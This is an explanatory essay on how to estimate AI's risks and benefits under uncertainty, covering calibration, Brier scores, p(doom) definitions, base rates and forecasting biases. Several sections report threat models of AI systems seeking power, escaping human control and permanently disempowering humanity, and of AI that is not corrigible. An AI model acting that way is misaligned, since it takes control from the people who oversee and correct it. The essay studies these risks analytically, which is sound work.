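# How to weigh AI's benefits against its dangers when both are uncertain

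## What a calibrated view of AI is

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software, reading medical scans or answering questions in ordinary language. These systems may speed up science and economic growth. They may also cause harm, from traffic accidents to human extinction. People with a calibrated view of AI give these outcomes probabilities that match how often such outcomes happen. They can then base their worries, hopes and actions on both the probabilities and the stakes.

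Experience so far has not settled either expectation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report drafted by language models and checked by staff at the research organisation RAND, describes the situation in early 2026. AI tools reportedly made programmers and machine-learning researchers much more productive, but aggregate economic statistics showed no effect. Some heads of leading laboratories expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, within one to four years. Much of the institutional preparation would not be ready by then.

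Neither the lack of growth nor the lack of a catastrophe so far proves much. Electricity took nearly forty years to show up in productivity figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes and biased lending decisions. The world could learn from all of these mistakes, but it could not learn from an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

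### Degrees of belief

If someone claims that AI has a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, the 3% cannot be a frequency, because this century happens only once. On the subjective interpretation of probability, it is the strength of somebody's belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic way to measure this. A person's degree of belief in an event is the price, in pounds, at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone whose price is 3 pence has a degree of belief of 0.03.

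This definition is hard to apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. The usual solution is to ask what price a person would consider fair for the bet, even if no bet takes place. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher behind much of this theory, wanted to measure belief as a basis of action, and observed that every decision is in a sense a bet. A government that spends nothing on preventing AI disasters has implicitly taken a position on how likely they are, or on how much its money could do to prevent them.

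A person's betting prices must also be consistent with each other. Suppose someone puts 20% on AI causing extinction through deliberate misuse, 10% on AI causing it without misuse, and only 25% on AI causing it at all. If each bet pays £1, an opponent can sell them the two separate bets for 30 pence, buy the combined bet from them for 25, and keep 5 pence whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and only beliefs that obey the rules of probability are safe from it. But those rules allow very different beliefs, including 90% on extinction and 10% on survival, or the reverse.

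One can also write a belief as odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1. Odds are easier to update than probabilities, because one accounts for new evidence by multiplying the odds by a number.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if about a fifth of the claims they give a 20% chance come true, about half of those they give 50%, and so on. *On Individual Risk* (2014) starts from a weaker requirement, which it calls overall calibration. This requires the average forecast probability to equal the proportion of events that occur over a long run. The paper treats this as a minimal sanity check. Failing it discredits a set of forecasts, but passing it shows little, since a forecaster who gives every day the long-run average chance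 of rain would pass, as would one who predicts every day correctly.

The Brier score can tell those two forecasters apart. Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) as a measure that would give forecasters no reason to say something other than what they thought. In its usual form today, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, the score is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.2² = 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does. A single result is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since one who scores 0.64 may have judged the chance exactly right.

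Over many forecasts the squares make honesty the best policy. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the score averages out at

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first term is due to chance, and no choice of *f* can remove it. The second is the penalty for reporting any probability other than *p*. Someone who believes the risk is 20% can expect a score of 0.16 for reporting 20%, 0.1825 for understating it as 5%, and 0.20 for overstating it as 40%.

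Brier illustrated his score with ten rain forecasts. It rained three times out of ten, so a forecast of 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21. The actual forecaster got a better score, about 0.095, by telling wet occasions from dry ones. (Brier printed figures twice as large because he counted the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately.) A good score therefore requires discrimination as well as calibration. Some philosophers go further and reject calibration as a test of belief. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, one set of beliefs can be better calibrated than another that gives every truth a higher probability and every falsehood a lower one.

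### Belief, feeling and action

A person who says that AI worries them may be reporting a probability, an emotion or an intention to act, and these can easily differ. Someone can put 5% on a disaster and sleep well, or lie awake over a chance they would call one in a million. *Risk as feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) draws on clinical and physiological research to show that people's emotional reactions to a risk often diverge from their own assessment of it, and that the emotion then often drives what they do. The paper also distinguishes the dread a person feels now from the emotions they expect to feel later. Foreseeable regret should be weighed with the other consequences of a choice, but present dread reflects the person's own state and is not direct evidence about AI.

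Hope also involves a probability estimate, a feeling and a decision. An investor may think it 10% likely that AI will produce a cure for some cancer, feel elated about it, and invest half their savings. The elation isn't evidence for the 10% estimate or a good reason to invest that much.

Calibration concerns only probabilities. Whether worry is proportionate also depends on the size of the harm and how much action can reduce it. Forecasts often leave out the effect of action. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a decision-maker who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular course of action would change that chance.

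Low probabilities can justify strong action. Suppose a disaster would kill a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, and a programme of safety testing would cut its probability from 3% to 2%. The programme would save 8 million lives in expectation, which means on average across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Even a very expensive programme would be worth having if it did that.

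Now suppose a company thinks it 60% likely that a new AI system for customer queries will fail for a day, at a cost of $10,000. A backup that halves the chance of failure would save $3,000 on average but cost $8,000, so the company should accept the risk, even though the failure is twenty times as likely as the disaster. Similarly, if the testing programme turned out to have no effect on the 3% chance of disaster, there would be no case for it, however terrible the disaster. There would still be a reason to look for something that works better.

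### Alarm and complacency

Alarm is more worry or action than the evidence and the stakes support, and complacency is less. A person's estimate of the risk therefore doesn't by itself make them alarmed or complacent. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and supports a permanent ban on AI research, without considering how it would set back medicine, may well be alarmed. A laboratory director who puts the risk at 20% and has effective safeguards available but doesn't use them is complacent.

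People who fear one of these errors tend to describe the other as minor. Sarma and colleagues present the argument for heavy preparation, which is that early spending on testing and expertise keeps its value even if powerful AI arrives late, while being unprepared could be disastrous. Grey and Segerie add that an existential catastrophe leaves no second attempt. Sarma and colleagues also present objections. Premature rules can entrench large firms and stop useful research, nobody can count the innovations that were never pursued, and the threat of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any further spending on safety. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and argue that drastic measures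 designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be ordinary in this sense.

The argument depends on that last "if", just as the opposing argument depends on "if powerful AI arrives early". Each side has described a real loss, but the expected size of that loss depends on how likely its condition is.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

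For most forecasts, we would now check the forecaster's record. We can calculate how long that record needs to be. Suppose one forecaster says that every case of a certain kind carries a 10% chance of disaster, and another says 1%. A disaster is ten times as probable on the 10% view, so each disaster multiplies the odds in favour of that view by 10. A case that ends safely is slightly more probable on the 1% view (0.99 against 0.90), so it multiplies those odds by 0.91.

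Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which makes it easy to average. If 10% is right, a case contributes on average

0.1 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln 0.91 ≈ 0.144

towards the 10% view. A factor of 20 between the two forecasters corresponds to ln 20, or about 3.0, so it takes about 21 independent cases. If 1% is right, the average case contributes only 0.071 in the other direction, and a factor of 20 takes about 42 cases. Nearly all the evidence then comes from disasters that fail to happen, and each of those says little.

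Weather forecasters collect that many cases in a few weeks, but extinction provides none, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. If humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, the 10% forecaster will have a Brier score of 0.01 and the 1% forecaster a score of 0.0001. The odds between them will have moved by that same factor of 0.91, which should change hardly anyone's mind.

Forecasters' accuracy on other questions might substitute for the missing record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a tested record on short-term questions), answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By September 2025, when the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the questions had answers. Participants'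 accuracy on those 38 did not correlate with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. A good short-term record therefore does not yet help anyone choose between a 10% and a 1% estimate of that risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), that a much longer record would not help either. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always states it, while G never goes below 1% and so overstates every smaller risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only about one question in a hundred, and even there G's Brier penalty, (*f* − *p*)² for a forecast *f* and true probability *p*, is at most 0.0001. If F and G forecast different events, luck affects their scores far more than this penalty does,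 so each would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts before we could be 95% sure that F would have the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors more heavily, each would need on the order of a hundred million.

The figures depend heavily on that set-up. If F and G forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and a rough calculation reduces the trillion to tens of thousands. That is still far more than any record on rare disasters contains, so a forecaster can have an excellent record while habitually overstating small risks.

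The two authors infer that governments should set these probabilities aside and reject policies, such as restrictions on AI development, that look compelling only if the risk is high. But they also say that such restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader objected beneath the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. The objection is fair, because the claim that restrictions would increase the risk is also a forecast with no track record to support it.

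Some probabilities that nobody can score may still be better supported than others. No one has a record at forecasting extinction by asteroid, yet the essay itself accepts estimates of that risk, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) warns that even such a calculation holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a physicist calculates a risk of one in a billion, but the calculation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk would be one in ten thousand if it did. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in ten million to the risk, a hundred times the calculated figure.

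AI has no record comparable to that of small asteroid impacts, and no physical law relates minor AI accidents to extinction. Anyone estimating the probability that AI causes extinction therefore has to use weaker evidence: how earlier technologies turned out, what current systems do, which questions will be answered within a few years, and why informed people disagree.

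## Turning a general worry or hope into questions with answers

People could agree about everything AI does this century and still disagree about whether "AI is dangerous" or "AI will transform medicine" was true. Before anyone can give such a claim a probability, they have to specify an event, how large it must be, a date, and a comparison with what would have happened without AI.

An extreme form of the worry is that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. This includes an event and a date, but it's unclear what counts as extinction, since a few hundred people might survive in bunkers. We could decide that fewer than 5,000 survivors count as extinction. "Cause" is harder to define. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus, some people will blame the chatbot and others the terrorist. We can avoid that argument by asking whether humanity would have survived if AI had never become more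 capable than it was in 2025.

The comparison can also include disasters that AI prevents. Suppose advanced AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction, but removes 1 percentage point of extinction risk from other sources, such as natural pandemics. Developing it then raises the total risk by only 2 points.

The hope about medicine needs to be made specific in the same way. One version is that by 2050 life expectancy at birth in Britain will be at least two years higher than if AI had stayed at its 2025 level. Without the comparison, AI would get the credit for gains that came from people smoking less. Nobody can observe a Britain where AI stayed at that level, so researchers would have to estimate its life expectancy, perhaps from trials of individual treatments or from hospitals that adopted AI late. The answer would be approximate, but researchers would at least know which evidence to collect.

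A precise question can still fail to measure what matters. "Will an AI system pass a medical licensing exam?" has a clear answer, but knowing it gives little information about how long patients live. The problem is worse for existential risk. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive. Question writers therefore have to weigh how soon an answer will come against how much it will reveal.

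### Why p(doom) figures cannot be compared

People often state their worry as a "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. They usually give the figure without a date or a definition, and both can change when others repeat it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say that the term typically refers to human extinction this century, but their own formula also covers permanent disempowerment, in which people survive without control over their future. They also report the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, one in six overall and about one in ten from AI, as probabilities of extinction by 2100. In *The Precipice*, Ord gave them as probabilities of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, a category that includes futures with billions of people alive.

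Some figures also depend on a condition. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, the 89 people who answered both before and after gave a median estimate of 70% that *unimpeded* AI development would result in extinction or severe disempowerment. Someone who gives that estimate, but thinks governments are 50% likely to intervene and expects intervention to work, has an overall estimate of 35%.

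Dates and definitions can make a disagreement look larger or smaller. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a study of two groups, one concerned about AI and one sceptical. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When asked about the next 1,000 years and a broader set of outcomes, which included the loss of half the world's population together with a large fall in wellbeing, they gave 40% and 30%. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about timing. That is plausible, but some of the agreement may come from the broader definition.

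### Breaking a danger into steps

A large question is easier to argue about when it is split into smaller ones. The answers can then be combined, because the probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B *given that A has happened*.

Carlsmith (2021) used this rule in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He asked whether people would lose control of AI systems by 2070. He meant systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how power works. Such systems might seek power because it helps with almost any goal. He split the danger into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

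The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports their median answers, which the table shows beside his own.

| Premise, given all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
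| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | about 5% | about 0.2% |

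The table shows where the two sides disagree. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving them a combined probability of 42% to his 21%, but much more optimistic about what happens once dangerous systems are in use. Carlsmith expected warning signs and strong incentives to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes, but he doubted that every developer would be careful or that countries would coordinate. The last premise depends on how bad a future run by AI would be, which is partly an ethical question, as he points out, and a good forecasting record is little help in answering it.

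A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that its 5% estimate means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen, which seemed far too confident. That 95% combines the chances that each of the report's premises fails. About 35 points come from the chance that nobody can build the relevant AI systems by 2070, 13 from the chance that incentives to build them are weak, and 31 from the chance that safe versions turn out not to be much harder to build. Only the remaining 15 or so come from the chance that safe versions are much harder to build but people contain the damage. Someone who thinks 5% is too low can say which of these chances Carlsmith has overstated.

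In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10%. He could double the product without a dramatic change of mind by raising both of his 40% figures to 57%.

### Four factors and two routes

Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, use four probabilities. The first, *p*₁, is that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Given that, *p*₂ is the probability that it takes over the most important decisions, and *p*₃ the probability that its goals then conflict with human flourishing. If its goals are good at first, *p*₄ is the probability that it is not corrigible, which means that it fails to correct its goals when circumstances change or mistakes come to light. There are two routes to disaster, so

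p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If all four are 50%, the routes contribute 12.5% and 6.25%, for a total of about 19%.

Growiec and Prettner also give sets of values that roughly reproduce well-known people's published estimates of p(doom). They chose these values themselves and know of no study that has asked experts for the four probabilities, so the sets are not evidence about the risk. They do show that similar p(doom) figures can go with very different chances of abundance. The 50% set, which they match to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20%, gives only a 6% chance of a takeover by AI with good and correctable goals, the outcome they associate with explosive growth and abundance. The set they match to Elon Musk's 10–20% has *p*₁ = 100%, *p*₂ = 80% and the other two at 10%, which gives a 15% chance of doom and a 65% chance of abundance.

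The scheme has a large gap because it assumes that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over. The formula leaves out, for example, the risk that a person uses AI to make a devastating weapon. The two economists acknowledge that they omit accidents and misuse, and conclude that the total risk is higher than their model allows for.

### Breaking a benefit into steps

Claims about benefits seldom get this treatment, but it works just as well for them. The claim about British life expectancy could need four things to go right:

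1. By 2035, AI greatly increases the number of promising new treatments (70%).
2. Given that, many of them pass clinical trials by 2042 (50%).
3. Given that, they work against enough common causes of death to add two years if most patients receive them (30%).
4. Given that, the health service provides them to most patients early enough to affect the 2050 figures (60%).

These percentages are illustrations. Their product is 6%, which may surprise someone who was confident that AI would transform medicine. The third step is the least likely of the four because two years is a large gain. Lowering the threshold to six months might raise that step's probability to 70% and the product to 15%.

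The 6% is also too low as an estimate of the whole claim, because it covers only new treatments. AI could also lengthen lives through earlier diagnosis or safer driving, or by making the country richer. Carlsmith's 5% similarly leaves out some possibilities, such as developers building dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives. He calls such estimates lower bounds, and would have added a percentage point or two for cases like this.

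### How long chains mislead

Multiplying several probabilities magnifies differences in the estimates. Six steps at 60% each give about 5%, while six at 90% give 53%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Errors distort an estimate most when they all run in the same direction. Suppose a forecast multiplies six probabilities, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.2. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.6. If a gloomy forecaster overstates all six by that factor, the product will be about three times too high.

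Critics argue that long chains are also biased, and they call this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to say 95% or 99%, so each extra step lowers the total, even when that step is nearly certain. They also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they give each step the probability it seems to have today.

That second mistake can be very large. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world's institutions are equally likely to be careless or careful, and that each of six steps towards a disaster has a 90% chance if they are careless and a 30% chance if they are careful. Viewed separately, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying the six gives 5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, which is 27%. The multiplication ignores that each step that happens is evidence the institutions are careless, so the second step should get 75% if the first has happened,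 and the third 84% if both have.

Carlsmith took the objection seriously, but replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires. He also tried a shorter version, putting 65% on the systems being possible, 35% on safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% on the unsafe ones then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. He admitted that this is weak reassurance, because he was already used to his original numbers.

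The superforecasters provide a better test because they also estimated the overall probability directly. Their estimate was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. That gap is consistent with the bias the critics describe, though some of it may come from the use of medians. For example, three forecasters might judge two steps, with one giving 50% and 10%, another 10% and 50%, and the third 10% and 10%. Their products are 5%, 5% and 1%, so the median product is 5%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. A fivefold gap can therefore appear even when every forecaster is consistent.

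### How long lists mislead

Listing many routes to an outcome has the opposite effect. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in a 1994 paper on what they called support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, rather than the events themselves, by how much support for each description comes to mind. If *s*(A) is the support for A and *s*(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

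*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Splitting a general possibility into parts reminds people of cases they had overlooked, so they tend to judge the parts together as more likely than the whole. In one experiment, people's separate estimates for death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to more than the estimate for natural causes as a group.

Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 3% chance may raise that to 8% after considering viruses, wars, power failures and rogue systems one at a time. The same person might become too hopeful after reading a list of twenty diseases that AI could cure. The higher figure may still be right, because the list may include a real danger or benefit that they had forgotten. The difference between the two estimates shows only that at least one of them is wrong.

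Since chains tend to lower estimates and lists tend to raise them, it makes sense to use both and reconcile the results. Suppose someone's first guess at the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is 3%. They write it down, then estimate one route as a chain: an 80% chance that AI capable of overpowering humanity exists by then, a 15% chance that people lose control of it, a 20% chance that they never regain it, and a 40% chance that nearly everyone dies as a result. The product is about 1%. When they list the routes instead, they give 2% to loss of control, 1.5% to viruses designed with AI, 0.5% to war and 1% to everything else, for a total of 5%.

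They now have two figures for loss of control, 1% and 2%, and can look for why they differ. Perhaps they estimated the chance of never regaining control with today's world in mind, rather than a world that had already lost it. Raising that step to 30% brings the chain to 1.4%, which they also use in the list. They may also notice that most pandemics and wars would leave far more than 5,000 survivors, and reduce those two entries to 0.5% and 0.1%. If they halve "everything else" to 0.5%, the list adds up to 2.5%. This is close to the first guess, but they now know what it depends on.

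### How the form of the answer changes it

All of this assumes that people mean the numbers they give, but they may not mean them when the probabilities are very small. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the risks in its 2022 tournament. Their median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 2% from AI and 5% from any cause, between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

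The institute then asked people from the same sample again, but first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and had them answer by completing the phrase "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000, and the median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

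The lower figure is not necessarily what people really believe. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. A person who says 2% may mean the same thing, since percentages encourage people to think in whole numbers between 1 and 99. Karger also mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

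At the time of the interview, nobody had repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. Both groups may be less easily swayed, because many experts already had a figure in mind and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. But even an effect much smaller than the one on the public could change an estimate tenfold.

Researchers can at least find out which format works best for rare events whose frequency they know. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that someone in the United States dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true chance of about 1 in 50,000. A single success is weak evidence, and Karger said it was still unclear whether examples help on average.

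People can check their own probability estimates by writing them both as a percentage and as "1 in N". Someone who is comfortable with "2%" but not with "1 in 50" hasn't yet decided what they believe. People can also compare an estimate with familiar chances, including common ones such as rolling a six (1 in 6) as well as rare ones. The same check works for hopes. A patient who hears of a 2% chance that AI will produce a cure for their disease within five years should expect 49 out of 50 such hopes to fail.

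## Finding a starting estimate in the history of technology

The estimates so far have come from first impressions or from breaking a question into parts. A first estimate can also come from how similar cases turned out. If 12 of a city's last 20 large building projects went over budget, 60% is a sensible first guess at the chance that the next one will, before anyone reads the plans. That 60% is called a base rate, and the 20 projects are its reference class. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this kind of forecasting in the 1970s because people planning a project tend to think about its details and forget how often such projects go wrong.

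In reference class forecasting, the forecaster chooses a class of past cases, counts the cases and their outcomes, and turns the counts into a probability. They then repeat this with an alternative class to see how much the probability depends on the choice of class.

### Twenty-four technologies and no extinctions

An obvious reference class for whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is the technologies that changed whole economies. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because they have many uses in many industries. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24, from the domestication of plants through writing, the steam engine and electricity to the computer and nanotechnology, and none of them has caused human extinction.

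The simple frequency is 0/24, or zero, but an event that has not happened in 24 cases may still happen in the 25th. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for this situation in the 18th century. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* cases, its probability in the next case is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule starts by treating every possible value of the underlying chance, from 0 to 100%, as equally plausible. Each safe case makes the high values less plausible, and the rule gives the average of all the values, weighted by plausibility. For 24 safe technologies, that average is 1/26, or about 3.8%. This is the chance that the next such technology causes extinction within a period as long as the others have existed, so the chance of extinction by 2100 should be somewhat lower.

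The British statistician Harold Jeffreys preferred a starting assumption that gives more weight to values near 0% and 100%. His version is (*s* + ½)/(*n* + 1), which comes to 0.5/25, or 2%.

A third method, the "rule of three", gives a rough upper limit. If each technology had a chance *p* of causing extinction, the probability of 24 safe cases would be (1 − *p*)²⁴, which is about 4% when *p* is 3/24, or 12.5%. A risk of 12.5% would make the record surprising, but 24 cases are too few to rule it out.

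### How much comes from the starting assumption

Laplace's and Jeffreys' figures both depend heavily on the assumptions made before the first case. Someone using either rule before the domestication of plants would have given farming a 50% chance of wiping out humanity. On Laplace's assumption, the chance that all 24 technologies would turn out safe was only 1 in 25. The record is therefore evidence against his assumption as well as against a high risk.

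A more general formula shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a forecaster begins with an estimate *m* and holds it as firmly as if it rested on *w* past cases. After *s* events in *n* real cases, the estimate becomes

(*wm* + *s*) / (*w* + *n*).

Laplace's rule has *m* = 50% and *w* = 2. Someone who began with *m* = 0.1% and the same *w* would get 0.002/26, or 1 in 13,000, from the same 24 technologies. That is 500 times lower than the estimate from Laplace's rule.

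Some choices about the class matter much less. For example, the computer, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology are still changing the world, so it is early to count them as safe. Removing them raises Laplace's figure only to 1/22, or about 4.5%.

The estimate also depends heavily on which technologies we count. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, because they have few economic uses. If the class is instead technologies that could kill billions of people within months, and we count nuclear and biological weapons as its two members, Laplace's rule gives 1/4. If we count 10,000 inventions of every kind, it gives about 0.01%. If AI is unlike anything before it, the class is empty and the rule returns its starting assumption of 50%.

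### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Another approach is to count years survived instead of technologies. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall asked how high the natural risk of extinction could be, given that modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of extinction is a constant *μ*, the probability of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. It is probably also below 1 in 87,000, a rate at which the chance of lasting that long is about one in ten.

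Over the 74 years to 2100, these limits amount to about 0.5% and 0.09%. They cover all natural causes combined, including unidentified ones. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second limit to about 0.009%.

None of these is a base rate for AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that the limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, and they think man-made risks are probably larger. In their example, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the near-certain limit on natural risk.

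The limits are still useful for comparison. Someone who gives AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100 is claiming that it is at least six times, and probably more than 30 times, as dangerous as all natural hazards combined, including asteroids, volcanoes and diseases. That may be true, but supporting it requires evidence about AI.

### Why survivors get a misleading count

People can only study the history of technology if their species has survived it, so they will find no extinctions in their past whether the risk was high or low. Suppose 1,000 worlds each develop 24 technologies, and each technology carries a 10% risk of extinction. About 80 worlds survive. Their inhabitants count 24 safe cases, apply Laplace's rule and estimate the risk at 3.8%, which is far too low. If the risk is instead 0.1%, about 976 of the 1,000 worlds survive, and their inhabitants count the same 24 safe cases.

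Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered this problem for natural risks by modelling how long a species takes to become able to do science and study its own past. If that time varies by chance, high extinction rates mostly leave survivors who developed science unusually early, and those survivors look back on a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low extinction rate. In the simplest model, the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop.

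The record is useless only if science always takes close to 200,000 years. The three researchers find this implausible, partly because some communities in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread.

Their answer works less well for technologies. Hardly anyone could ask about the risk from AI before computers were invented, so nearly everyone who asks lives after most of the technologies on the list were invented. This resembles the case in which science takes a fixed time, so the 24 safe technologies are weaker evidence about extinction than they seem.

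Smaller disasters avoid the problem because they leave survivors to count them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against the extinction rates of other mammals and the frequency of large asteroid impacts. We can check the list of technologies in a similar way by asking how many of them led to mass death. The three-masted sailing ship counts as a safe case on that list, even though such ships carried European diseases to the Americas that killed a large part of the population.

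### How often warnings turn out to be false

Sceptics often cite the record of earlier fears instead. In *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), an essay for the technology-policy think tank ITIF, David Moschella writes that people have expected humanlike inventions to get out of control since Frankenstein, and that predictions of "the end of work" have always been wrong. A base rate would also have to count the warnings that came true.

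In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner searched for cases in which somebody claimed that a government had regulated something harmless. They found 88 and examined the evidence on each. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm if the authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave scientists high confidence that the risk did not exist. This definition comes from *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Only four of the 88 cases met it. The full list divides as follows.

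| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

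The 4 false warnings among the 88 cases don't show how often warnings in general are false, because the list isn't a representative sample. Critics had already called every case on it a false alarm, and most of the cases came from a few books. The list leaves out true warnings that nobody disputed, such as the one about the drug thalidomide, and mistaken warnings that nobody wrote about.

The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low by leaving out those that no regulator acted on. The MMR scare, for example, was mistaken and led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children, but it doesn't count. If we set aside the unsettled cases and compare the four false alarms with the 28 real risks, one in eight was false. If all 11 unregulated alarms were mistaken too, the share rises to 15 in 43, or 35%. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.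 A list gathered in this way is too weak to support their conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

A less one-sided sample gives a higher figure. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book in which Allan Mazur of Syracuse University checked 31 public controversies about health risks from 1948 to 1971 against later knowledge. An earlier researcher had selected the cases. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) mistaken.

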